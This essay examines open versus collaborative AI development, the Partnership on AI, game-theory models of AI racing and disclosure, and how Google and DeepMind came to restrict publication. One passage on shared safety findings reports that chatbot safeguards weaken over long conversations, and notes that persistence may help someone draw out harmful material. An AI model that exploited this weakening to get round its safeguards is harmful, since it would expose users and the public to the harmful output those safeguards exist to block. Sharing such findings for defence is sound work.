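# Open and closed development of AI, and the sharing of best practices between competing companies

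## What companies mean by open, collaborative AI development

Open, collaborative development of artificial intelligence (AI) roughly means that companies and researchers publish or exchange what they know about building AI systems and keeping them safe, while still competing to sell them. The shared material includes research papers, software, test methods, warnings about attacks and whole AI models.

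At the launch of the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the London laboratory DeepMind, said, "Google and DeepMind strongly support an open, collaborative process for developing AI." Google had bought DeepMind two years earlier. The Partnership was a non-profit in which large technology companies planned to discuss AI and work out good ways of handling it.

*The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) printed the whole statement, in which Suleyman went on to call the new group "a huge step forward" that would break down barriers so that AI teams could share best practices. He also wanted it to study how AI could benefit society most, take up ethical concerns and help people in other fields engage with the work. The statement was the company's position as much as his own. Partnership on AI later printed the same words on the profile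 page of Greg Corrado, a senior Google scientist on its board, and the anniversary timeline in its *Progress Through Partnership* attributes them to both men.

### What the founders promised in 2016

The founders of the Partnership on AI were Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google together with DeepMind. Apple is not in the launch announcement but is on later lists of founders, including the one in the Partnership's *About Us*. OpenAI, then less than a year old, did not join, and The Register (2016) called it "conspicuous for its absence".

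In the blog post *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), Suleyman argued that whether AI fulfilled its potential would depend on how much public engagement, transparency and ethical discussion surrounded it, as well as on algorithms and data. He said companies needed "new models of open collaboration and accountability" because AI's effects could be so large. Ralf Herbrich of Amazon spoke more plainly of customer trust. Parloff was more skeptical in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (2016). He noted that the members already competed in consumer electronics and business software, and he thought the group was at least partly an effort to calm public fears about AI. These motives are compatible, but they are all mainly reasons to talk to the public, and they leave it rather unclear what one company should share with another.

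The press release, which TelecomTV reprinted in *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), was more concrete. The founders promised money and research resources, equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate board members, and research under an open licence. The research would cover ethics, fairness, privacy, interoperability, reliability and how people work with AI systems. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) described a broader commitment, in which the group would also publish the details of its discussions and meetings. McGill University's list of founding tenets included a culture of "cooperation, trust, and openness" among AI scientists and engineers.

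No company promised in these announcements to publish its models or its methods for making them more powerful. Almost all the research topics on the list concern safety knowledge, which helps a developer find, prevent or limit harm from models. A company could keep every promise of 2016 without sharing any capability knowledge, which helps a developer make models more powerful.

The founders wrote that the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies", to which eWeek's reporter sensibly added "for the moment at least". The organisation continued to deny that it was a lobby, but on its About Us page it offered itself as a resource to policymakers. According to its own timeline, it "enters the policy sphere" in 2023, with a policy forum and a steering committee, and in 2025 it contributed to drafting the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Advising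 on a draft alongside academics and charities differs from lobbying for a client, but the difference is small when some of the members are companies whose conduct the voluntary code is meant to guide.

### What the Partnership has produced

Companies help fund the Partnership, which raises concerns about its independence. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes the safeguards. The bylaws require as many non-profit as for-profit directors, and Google and DeepMind share a single seat. Companies give their main funding as general support, not tied to particular projects. Directors approve the overall research strategy but do not control the findings of individual projects. These rules make it harder for a company to suppress a recommendation it dislikes, but they don't require companies to follow the Partnership's recommendations.

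The Partnership mostly produces guidance, and several of its documents deal directly with sharing. In 2020 it launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that it says holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. In 2021 it published norms for deciding how to release AI research responsibly, which Meta cited a year later when it released OPT-175B, a large language model. In 2022 Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on "data enrichment", the human work of labelling and checking training data. In 2023 the Partnership published guidance on safely releasing large general-purpose models and a framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI generates or alters. Eighteen organisations that support the framework have written case studies for it, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), and Google's came in the final round.

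Most of this record comes from the Partnership's own timeline, which lists publications, citations and adoptions. It does not measure whether an adopted practice prevented any harm. Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, came close to conceding this in July 2026, when she said in a Partnership on AI release that the field has plenty of principles but lacks "a verified, shared baseline of what good practice actually looks like". The Partnership is now building a public register, the Global AI Progress Hub, where companies and others can document their practices and the results. It is due to open to the public in spring 2027. Ten years is a long time for a best-practice body to go without such a baseline, although the practices at issue have changed a good deal in that time.

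Partnership on AI has a broad membership, with more than 150 partners in July 2026, but several leading AI developers are missing. The partner list in its *Annual Report 2025* includes Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, one of which was absent in 2016. The list does not include Anthropic, xAI, the French developer Mistral, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The other partners include broadcasters, universities, civil-liberties groups and United Nations agencies. Partnership on AI announced five more partners in April 2026, none of them a large model developer. It also announced six in September and eight in October.

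Companies that join also commit to fairly little. Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* page lists adopting the recommendations as one way of taking part, alongside attending meetings, sitting on committees and helping to educate policymakers.

### Models, weights and the frontier

In 2016, the founders could leave "developing AI" vague. Arguments about sharing are now more specific and depend on what a few terms mean.

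An AI model is the trained core of a product such as a chatbot. During training, a computer gradually adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the **model weights**, to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. They can also train it further to change its behaviour, including by weakening the developer's safeguards.

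With a **closed model**, such as Google's Gemini, the developer keeps the weights and other people use the model only through the developer's service. The developer can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Google also releases **open-weight models**, such as Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. "Open-weight" is a narrower claim than "open source" because the developer may still keep the training data and code private. Outsiders may then be able to run and alter the model but not rebuild it.

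A **frontier developer** is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Which companies qualify changes over time, and a large company with many AI products may not be one of them. The distinction matters for sharing because a mistake or a leaked method could have the largest consequences when it involves the most capable models.

A **best practice** is a way of testing, securing or releasing models that developers recommend to one another. The Partnership's goals, as described on its About Us page, are broader. They cover the research, development, testing and "fielding" of AI, and include fairness, privacy and explanation as well as safety. Usually nobody has shown that a practice is actually the best one. It can be given the label because several companies agree on it, well before there is evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

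### Open without collaboration, and collaboration without openness

The two adjectives in Suleyman's sentence describe separate things. "Open" concerns who can see or use the result, and "collaborative" concerns whether separate organisations work together to produce it or exchange it by agreement.

Google was open without collaborating when it released TensorFlow, a software library for building and training models, and word2vec, a tool for representing words as lists of numbers. Any competitor could use the code without giving anything back, and Google didn't need anyone's agreement to release it.

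Companies can also collaborate without being open. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023, share safety and security information with each other, some of it in confidence. Commercial contracts can be just as closed. Microsoft had put a reported $10 billion into OpenAI in a deal that let it build OpenAI's models into its own products and sell the technology to its cloud customers, but the public could see very little of this close cooperation between rivals. In an interview that appears in Kowatek's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman says he loves Sam Altman*, Suleyman, who had moved to Microsoft by then, said of OpenAI, "It is true that we have ferocious competition with them," and then described a deep partnership with the company.

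Some joint work is open as well. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) looks after free software that much of the industry relies on: PyTorch for training models, DeepSpeed for making training more efficient, vLLM for running finished models and Ray for spreading work across many computers. No single vendor controls the foundation, and anyone can use the code. A newer body, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), promotes open software for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. It passed 300 members in October 2026, within a year of its start. Competitors may accept this kind of sharing because both foundations deal with tools for building, running and using models, so companies can share the tools and still compete on the models themselves.

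Companies have sometimes appeared to choose between openness and collaboration. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI had not joined the AI Alliance, a coalition that Meta and IBM set up to promote open development. All of these companies except Amazon had joined the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and ITPro suggested that this was perhaps why they were reluctant to join the alliance. Both groups were collaborative, but they differed over how much to share with everyone else.

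### What is shared, and with whom

It is therefore more useful to ask what a company shares and with whom than whether it shares at all. Anything shared with the public also reaches rivals and governments, so the last two columns below cover only sharing that excludes the public.

| What passes | To the public | To rivals only | To governments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability knowledge | Google's TensorFlow software | | |
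| Safety knowledge | Findings that chatbot safeguards weaken in long conversations | Exchanges within the Frontier Model Forum | Technical documentation that regulators can demand |
| Model weights | Google's Gemma models | OpenAI's models in Microsoft products, under contract | |
| Incident reports | The AI Incident Database | | Serious-incident reports under the EU's AI Act |

The four empty cells are poor evidence that companies don't share in those ways, because such sharing may well happen under contracts and secrecy rules that keep outsiders from seeing it. The Microsoft example fits only loosely, because a licence to use a model need not include a copy of its weights.

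The government column also has problems. Partnership on AI compared the documentation that leading policy frameworks require for large general-purpose models, and found enough differences to recommend a common baseline. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Finlay made the broader complaint that policymakers are taking consequential decisions with limited transparency and without verified measurements. Her remedy is science that researchers publish, debate and revise, which is an argument for the public column. A regulator can learn something useful from a confidential report, but independent researchers cannot check it.

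Openness has a drawback in the same row of the table. Leibowicz and Saltz (2026) report in *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* that some AI laboratories have documented how their safeguards weaken over many turns of conversation. Competitors can then test their own chatbots for the same fault, and clinicians can warn patients. But someone who wants a chatbot to produce harmful material also learns that continuing the conversation may work. A general warning would help that person far less than a working script.

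Sharing weights carries larger benefits and risks, because the recipient gets the working model. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model closely, and a small company can build a product on it. Direct competitors and criminals can use it too, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. A company that files an incident report risks embarrassment and possibly a lawsuit, while much of the benefit goes to competitors who avoid the same failure.

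For every cell, including the empty ones, the questions are whether the sharing makes AI safer, whether it helps a rival catch up, and how much it gives someone who intends harm beyond what they could already get elsewhere.

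## Why competitors would share knowledge, and when sharing raises risk

A company that publishes a useful idea also gives it to its competitors, so it needs a reason to publish. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, listed several reasons that don't depend on generosity. He mostly used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He also considered openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because he expected these to have different effects.

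### What a company gains by publishing

Hiring is one of the stronger reasons for a company to share its research. Researchers like to publish because it shows their skill to colleagues and future employers, and Bostrom thought this mattered most to the most capable young researchers. A company that forbids publication may lose these researchers to one that allows it. Doing original research also helps a company's staff keep up with what others discover.

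A company can also profit from an idea after giving it away. Competitors need time and effort to copy the idea, so the company may have the market to itself for a while. It may also sell something that the free idea makes more valuable, as when a software firm gives away a program and charges for support.

All of this explains why companies publish some research, but not why they would be fully open. A company can let its researchers publish enough to build their reputations while withholding the few methods that matter most commercially.

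Bostrom separated the social effects of openness by time period. In the short term, more people can use existing techniques at little cost, which he considered a small gain because so much was already public. The effect is less clear over a period long enough for new research to reach products. Companies may invest less in research if they can't keep the profits from it, but they also waste less effort duplicating each other's work and negotiating over patents. He thought one developer becoming somewhat more open would plausibly speed up progress, but he couldn't tell whether a general rule requiring openness would do the same. Faster progress seemed good to him over these periods, mainly because of its economic benefits.

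He worried most about the time around the arrival of very advanced AI. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could leave several developers at similar stages at that point. A developer might then be able to win only by dropping every safety method that takes time or reduces performance. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long term. He also saw a long-term benefit in openness generally, because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the gains from AI.

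This roughly matches the distinction between capability knowledge and safety knowledge, though some safety research also makes models more capable. Bostrom called his analysis preliminary, and it gives the likely direction of each effect but not its size.

### Safety as a collective action problem

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated safety as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), with each company doing what is best for itself and all of them ending up worse off. According to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), the paper argues that legal and economic incentives may encourage AI companies to cut corners on costly safety standards, as they have in other industries, and that existing competition law is unlikely to correct this on its own.

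The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses it to set out the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. Each cell below gives company A's payoff, then company B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
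|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Company A does better by racing whether B races (2 instead of 0) or not (4 instead of 3). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although they would each have got 3 if neither had raced.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also set out what makes cooperation more likely. The table suggests that it would help if companies gained more from holding back together, gained less from racing against a rival that holds back, or lost less from cooperating alone. The last change is relevant to shared safety methods, because a company may lose little by giving away a test for dangerous behaviour, even if it gets nothing in return. Trust matters too, but it isn't enough with these payoffs, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. Trust starts to help once the payoff for racing against a rival that holds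 back (4) falls below the payoff for holding back together (3).

The outcome when both sides race could also be much worse than the table suggests. If it were worse than letting the other side win, each side would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves reject the case for racing, partly because they think a race would bring catastrophic risks for the winner too. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that each side can influence the other's choice. They write mainly about rivalry between states, especially the United States and China. Companies, unlike states, are subject to courts and regulators, which should make agreements between them easier to enforce, at least when they are in the same country.

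### How a narrower gap can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the worry about close competition into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability, c, which covers its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

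The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as planned, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. If the winner's AI succeeds, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for **enmity**. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. With e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Companies can have high enmity in this sense without disliking each other, for example if the winner takes nearly the whole market.

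If every team knows every other team's capability, the result depends on the gap between the top two teams, which Armstrong and colleagues write as Δ. If the gap is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.4. Winning that way is worth about 0.4 to the second team and losing is worth 0.3 (60% of 0.5), so it would overtake.

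The leader has to cut its own safety until overtaking stops being worthwhile. That happens at 0.4, where the second team would have to go down to 0.2 to win and can expect 0.2 either way. In general the second team is indifferent when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero when the gap Δ is at least as large as the enmity e. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

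| Situation | Gap Δ | Enmity e | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Gap halves | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enmity halves | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both halve | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

If the leader shares capability knowledge with its closest rival and the gap between them halves, the risk rises from 60% to 80%. If the rival shares its discoveries with the leader instead, the gap widens and the risk falls.

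The last row matters because Armstrong and colleagues also recommend "sharing technologies or discoveries" as a way to reduce enmity, alongside building trust and merging projects. Sharing may therefore both narrow the gap and make losing less painful. In this model, it reduces risk only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the gap does. They don't estimate either effect, and companies could exchange research and still compete just as hard for customers.

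Sharing the prize is a more direct way to lower enmity. Bova and colleagues added a "windfall clause" to the model, under which companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. Suppose each company pledges half. If companies value the donations as highly as their own victory, effective enmity halves and the risk falls from 60% to 20%. If they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls only to about 0.31 and the risk is 36%. Enforcement is difficult because a company that earned such a windfall might be powerful enough to break its promise.

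Publication could also bring in new competitors. In the model with public information, each additional team raises the average risk toward 100%. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the paper's formula gives an average risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

### What shared safety knowledge would change

The model's most serious omission for questions about sharing is safety knowledge. In the model, a team always gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety, and no discovery can reduce that loss. The model is a poor argument against sharing in general because it leaves out the kind of sharing Bostrom found most attractive.

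A simple extension of the model suggests how much sharing safety knowledge could lower the risk. Suppose a shared testing method lets every team reach the same safety level as before while losing half as much speed. To overtake the leader, the second team must now give up twice as much safety as before, and the winner's safety becomes 2Δ/e. With the original gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk drops from 60% to 20%. If the companies also shared capability knowledge and the gap halved, the risk would return to 60%.

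Armstrong and colleagues found that risk falls when differences in capability become larger relative to the speed a team can gain by cutting precautions. They didn't study shared safety methods, but these have the same effect because they reduce the speed a team can gain that way.

The model also leaves out nearly everything that happens before the race ends. Each team makes one choice and can't react to what the others do. The model has no customers who might leave after a smaller accident and no regulators who might require a test. All teams feel the same enmity towards each other, and the only outcomes are success and disaster. The direction of each effect is therefore more believable than the percentages.

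### When it helps to know a rival's capabilities

Companies can exchange information about how advanced their models are without exchanging the methods behind them. Armstrong and colleagues found that even this could be dangerous. They compared teams that know every team's capability with teams that know only their own and with teams that don't even know their own. Their formulas give these average risks for two teams:

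| Enmity and range of capabilities | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on low safety, and two teams that know they are close push each other to lower safety. But making private knowledge public lowers the risk in the second row, so the paper's "curse of too much information" doesn't apply to every disclosure.

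It was perhaps reasonable to assume complete ignorance in 2013, when they argued that developers knew their resources but had little idea how hard advanced AI would be to build. That assumption is much less reasonable for companies that sell their models and publish test scores. In practice, the choice now is usually between partial and fuller knowledge.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh reached a more favourable conclusion about disclosure. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. The firms "race" if they develop at full speed and "pace" if they advance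 in line with the threshold.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Let g be the speed at which the threshold rises, as a fraction of the firms' full speed. Two boundaries then determine what the firms do:

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing together outweighs the danger, and lasting pacing is impossible.
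- If the risk is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.
- Between these boundaries, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Risk here means the chance of disaster per unit of time, adjusted for how it grows during a race. In the simplest version of the model, risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so either racing or pacing is possible at a risk of 0.6. If safety advances faster and g rises to 0.75, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium at a risk of 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh don't model shared research, but sharing safety knowledge would favour pacing if it made the threshold rise faster.

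They then suppose that each firm's newest model stays hidden for a fixed period before release. The delay changes nothing at low risk, where firms race anyway, or at high risk, where they keep pacing however long it is. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Each firm keeps to the safe pace because its rival would start racing if it discovered a violation, and a longer delay lets the violator build a larger lead before that happens. When the delay is too long, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would still prefer to pace together but each gains by cheating.

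The two models disagree mainly because they let firms do different things with the information. Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability in advance and allow a single decision about safety. A team that learns a rival is close can work out how much safety it must give up, but can't use that knowledge to hold the rival to an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability grows over time and firms can respond to each other, so a firm that sees its rival's capability can tell whether the rival is still pacing.

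The two models also differ on what happens when competitors are level. In the older model, a tie is the most dangerous position because a tiny cut in safety decides who wins everything. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, level firms can advance together, and a leader may even wait for its rival to catch up. Both firms keep earning profits, so a small lead is worth less than the whole prize.

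Repeated decisions seem closer to how AI companies behave, since they release one model after another and watch their competitors. That favours Fudenberg and Koh on the value of disclosure. In their model, however, all firms can observe a single safety threshold, which nobody knows how to measure for real AI systems. They also leave out harm from systems that a company is running only internally. Disclosure makes restraint possible under a wider range of conditions, but even with a very short delay, racing remains an equilibrium when each firm expects the other to race.

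### An experiment with a two-player race

These models describe how rational firms would behave, and people may behave differently. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with paid online participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

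The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, far more than a player could earn in the individual rounds. Each Unsafe choice raised the risk that the winner would lose everything. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

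The researchers recruited 471 people, and 340 finished. The main analysis used 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often with a 90% maximum risk than with 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The difference between the 60% and 90% groups was almost zero, at 0.03 standard deviations.

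The researchers added the 10% group later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The signs of the test statistics and regression estimates indicate that people chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was only 10%, though one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

People probably copy unsafe behaviour to some extent, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on the statistical method. In analyses that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, one of the main regressions found that after an opponent had chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 2.3 times as high. In a fuller version, the odds were about 1.8 times as high for players who had just chosen Safe. The estimate fell to about 1.3 times, and narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, in another analysis that allowed some pairs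 to be generally more reckless than others.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out players' first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly higher estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

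The copying result is at most suggestive of how AI companies would behave. Participants played online for a few minutes against an anonymous opponent, whereas companies make decisions over years, through managers, lawyers and engineers, and have reputations to protect. An accident in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, but the models above are about disasters that hurt everyone. The experiment can't show whether hiding capabilities makes a race safer or more dangerous, because all players could see their opponent's choices and progress, and no comparison group played without this information.

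### What complete publication would do

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan considered the extreme case in which every company immediately publishes all its capability findings. Surprisingly, companies would then slow down.

Gan's model has three laboratories, and each decides how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

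| Conditions | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories compete | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule limits all laboratories | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the difference by asking when a laboratory would accept one more month of delay. He measures the danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole race. A total of about 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers this total by at least 0.0025, which is the cost of waiting a month for profits. A competing laboratory accepts the delay only if it lowers the total by about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 is the same cost of waiting. Another 0.005 arises because the laboratory counts only one third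 of the danger that its own speed creates. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, where a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Complete publication removes the last two parts. No laboratory in Gan's model can then get ahead, because every finding reaches the others at once. Each laboratory's research also moves all of them forward, so it has to count all the danger that its research adds. The laboratories therefore move as slowly as they would under the common rule. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, closing the gap between the top teams makes disaster certain, because a team can still win by cutting safety.

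Bostrom had described a similar effect as a possible drawback of openness, since companies that can't profit from their discoveries may do less research. In Gan's model, the slowdown is a benefit because it leaves more time for safety. Whether slower research is actually beneficial depends on how dangerous the research is.

The model also gives some idea of how sharing could affect risk by improving safety knowledge. If safety research became 25% more productive and laboratories kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But in the model, competing laboratories respond by doing more capability research, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction, so the risk falls only to 66%.

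These figures are scenarios, not forecasts. Gan took two inputs, the 18-month race and the 75% risk, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that competing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research, and set the value of a head start so that the model reproduced that share. The 69 months are a result of the model. If the risk under competition is set to 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. If a full-speed race takes less than about 13 months, no value for the head start reproduces the assumed share of computing power.

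The slow pace is also hard to take literally, because a company that used 0.06% of its computing power for capability research would have nearly stopped developing new models. When Gan capped the common rule's delay to the finish at 12 months, the best result was a 30-month race with a 47% risk.

In practice, laboratories usually publish only part of their research, and publish it late. A delay keeps the publisher ahead until the release, and research kept private gives each laboratory a reason to hurry again. The model doesn't account for foreign competitors, who can also read the published findings. Gan acknowledges all three problems but doesn't calculate how much of the slowdown would remain. The older warning about narrowing the gap may be more relevant to a company that shares some of its methods but keeps the best ones private, because there is still a lead to win.

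## How Google and DeepMind went from publishing research to restricting it

In 2017, Google researchers published the design behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT before Google had released a comparable product. Google and DeepMind have since become much less willing to publish work that could help a competitor, although they still publish a great deal.

### What the Transformer paper gave away

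In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), eight researchers working at Google described the Transformer, a new design for models that process language. Most earlier language models read a sentence one word at a time, which made them slow to train. A Transformer compares all the words with each other at once, using a calculation called attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model computes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V collect these lists for the whole text. The model multiplies one word's query by every word's key to score how relevant each word is. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, to stop them growing too large. The softmax function then turns the scaled scores into weights that add up to 1. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model then averages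 the values using these weights.

Besides the formula, the researchers disclosed the number of layers, the training settings, the public translation data and the hardware, which for their larger model was eight Nvidia chips running for three and a half days. They also compared different versions of the design and released their code. A competitor could start from a working system and skip many of the failed experiments.

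Google used the design in BERT, a language model that it added to its search engine in 2019, and OpenAI used it in its GPT models, as Xataka's *Un avance de Google fue clave para OpenAI* recounts. OpenAI also did a lot of its own work, training its models to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, making them much larger, and tuning ChatGPT with human ratings of its answers. That tuning method grew out of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote together, partly as safety research. The paper is a good example of the open, collaborative process that DeepMind endorsed in 2016, and it also helped a competitor build a better product.

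Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* noted that Google was late to profit from the Transformer. Publication was only part of the reason. In a commentary on Advisor Perspectives (2023), former staff said several layers of management had to approve new ideas. Illia Polosukhin, who co-wrote the Transformer paper, said Google acted only on ideas that could become billion-dollar businesses. Google was also cautious about misuse. Google research executive Zoubin Ghahramani told the Associated Press that it wouldn't be responsible to let people mass-produce AI content without controls, and OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later, according to Fortune (2023).

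Google had the research, the code and plenty of computing power for five years before ChatGPT. Secrecy might have slowed OpenAI down, but it wouldn't have given Google a chatbot any sooner. Google also benefited from others' openness, since the Transformer built on an attention method for translation that university researchers published in 2014.

### Less detail about the largest models

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and then its chief executive, already had doubts about open publication when TIME profiled him in January 2023. He complained about "freeloaders", including some states, that read published research without contributing any. In February, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot (2023).

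OpenAI became more secretive at about the same time. Its GPT-4 technical report (March 2023) contained many test results and a long discussion of risks, but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point.

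Google's reports changed in a similar way. Google published the number of parameters (the individual model weights) and training tokens (the words or pieces of words in the training text) for PaLM, as DeepMind did for Chinchilla and OpenAI for GPT-3. Both numbers are especially useful to a competitor. Google withheld them for its next large model, PaLM 2, and for the larger versions of Gemini.

| Model | Developer and year of report | Parameters | Training tokens |
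|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| PaLM | Google, April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | Not given | Not given |
| PaLM 2 | Google, May 2023 | Not given | Not given |
| Gemini 1.0 | Google, December 2023 | Given only for the two smallest versions | Not given |

Competitors could use the parameter and token counts in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper to get a better model for a similar training budget, and one that was cheaper to run. Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so training it took about 5.0 × 10²³ operations. By the same estimate, Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³, with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times as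 much text, and it did better on most tests.

Google's reports on Gemini 1.5 (2024) and Gemini 2.5 (2025) added that the models use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network handles each token, but still gave neither number. Most of the detail that Google stopped publishing was therefore gone by the end of 2023, well before news of DeepMind's stricter publication rules.

Google also published some safety information late, and that delay is harder to defend as protecting a valuable method. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Google later published one, which was described in a headline as "meager". That August, British lawmakers accused DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay, Fortune reported.

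### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind was much more open about AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its genetic sequence. When it published the method in *Nature* in July 2021, it also released the code and model weights and put a large collection of predicted structures in a free database. More than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold 2, according to Sherwood News.

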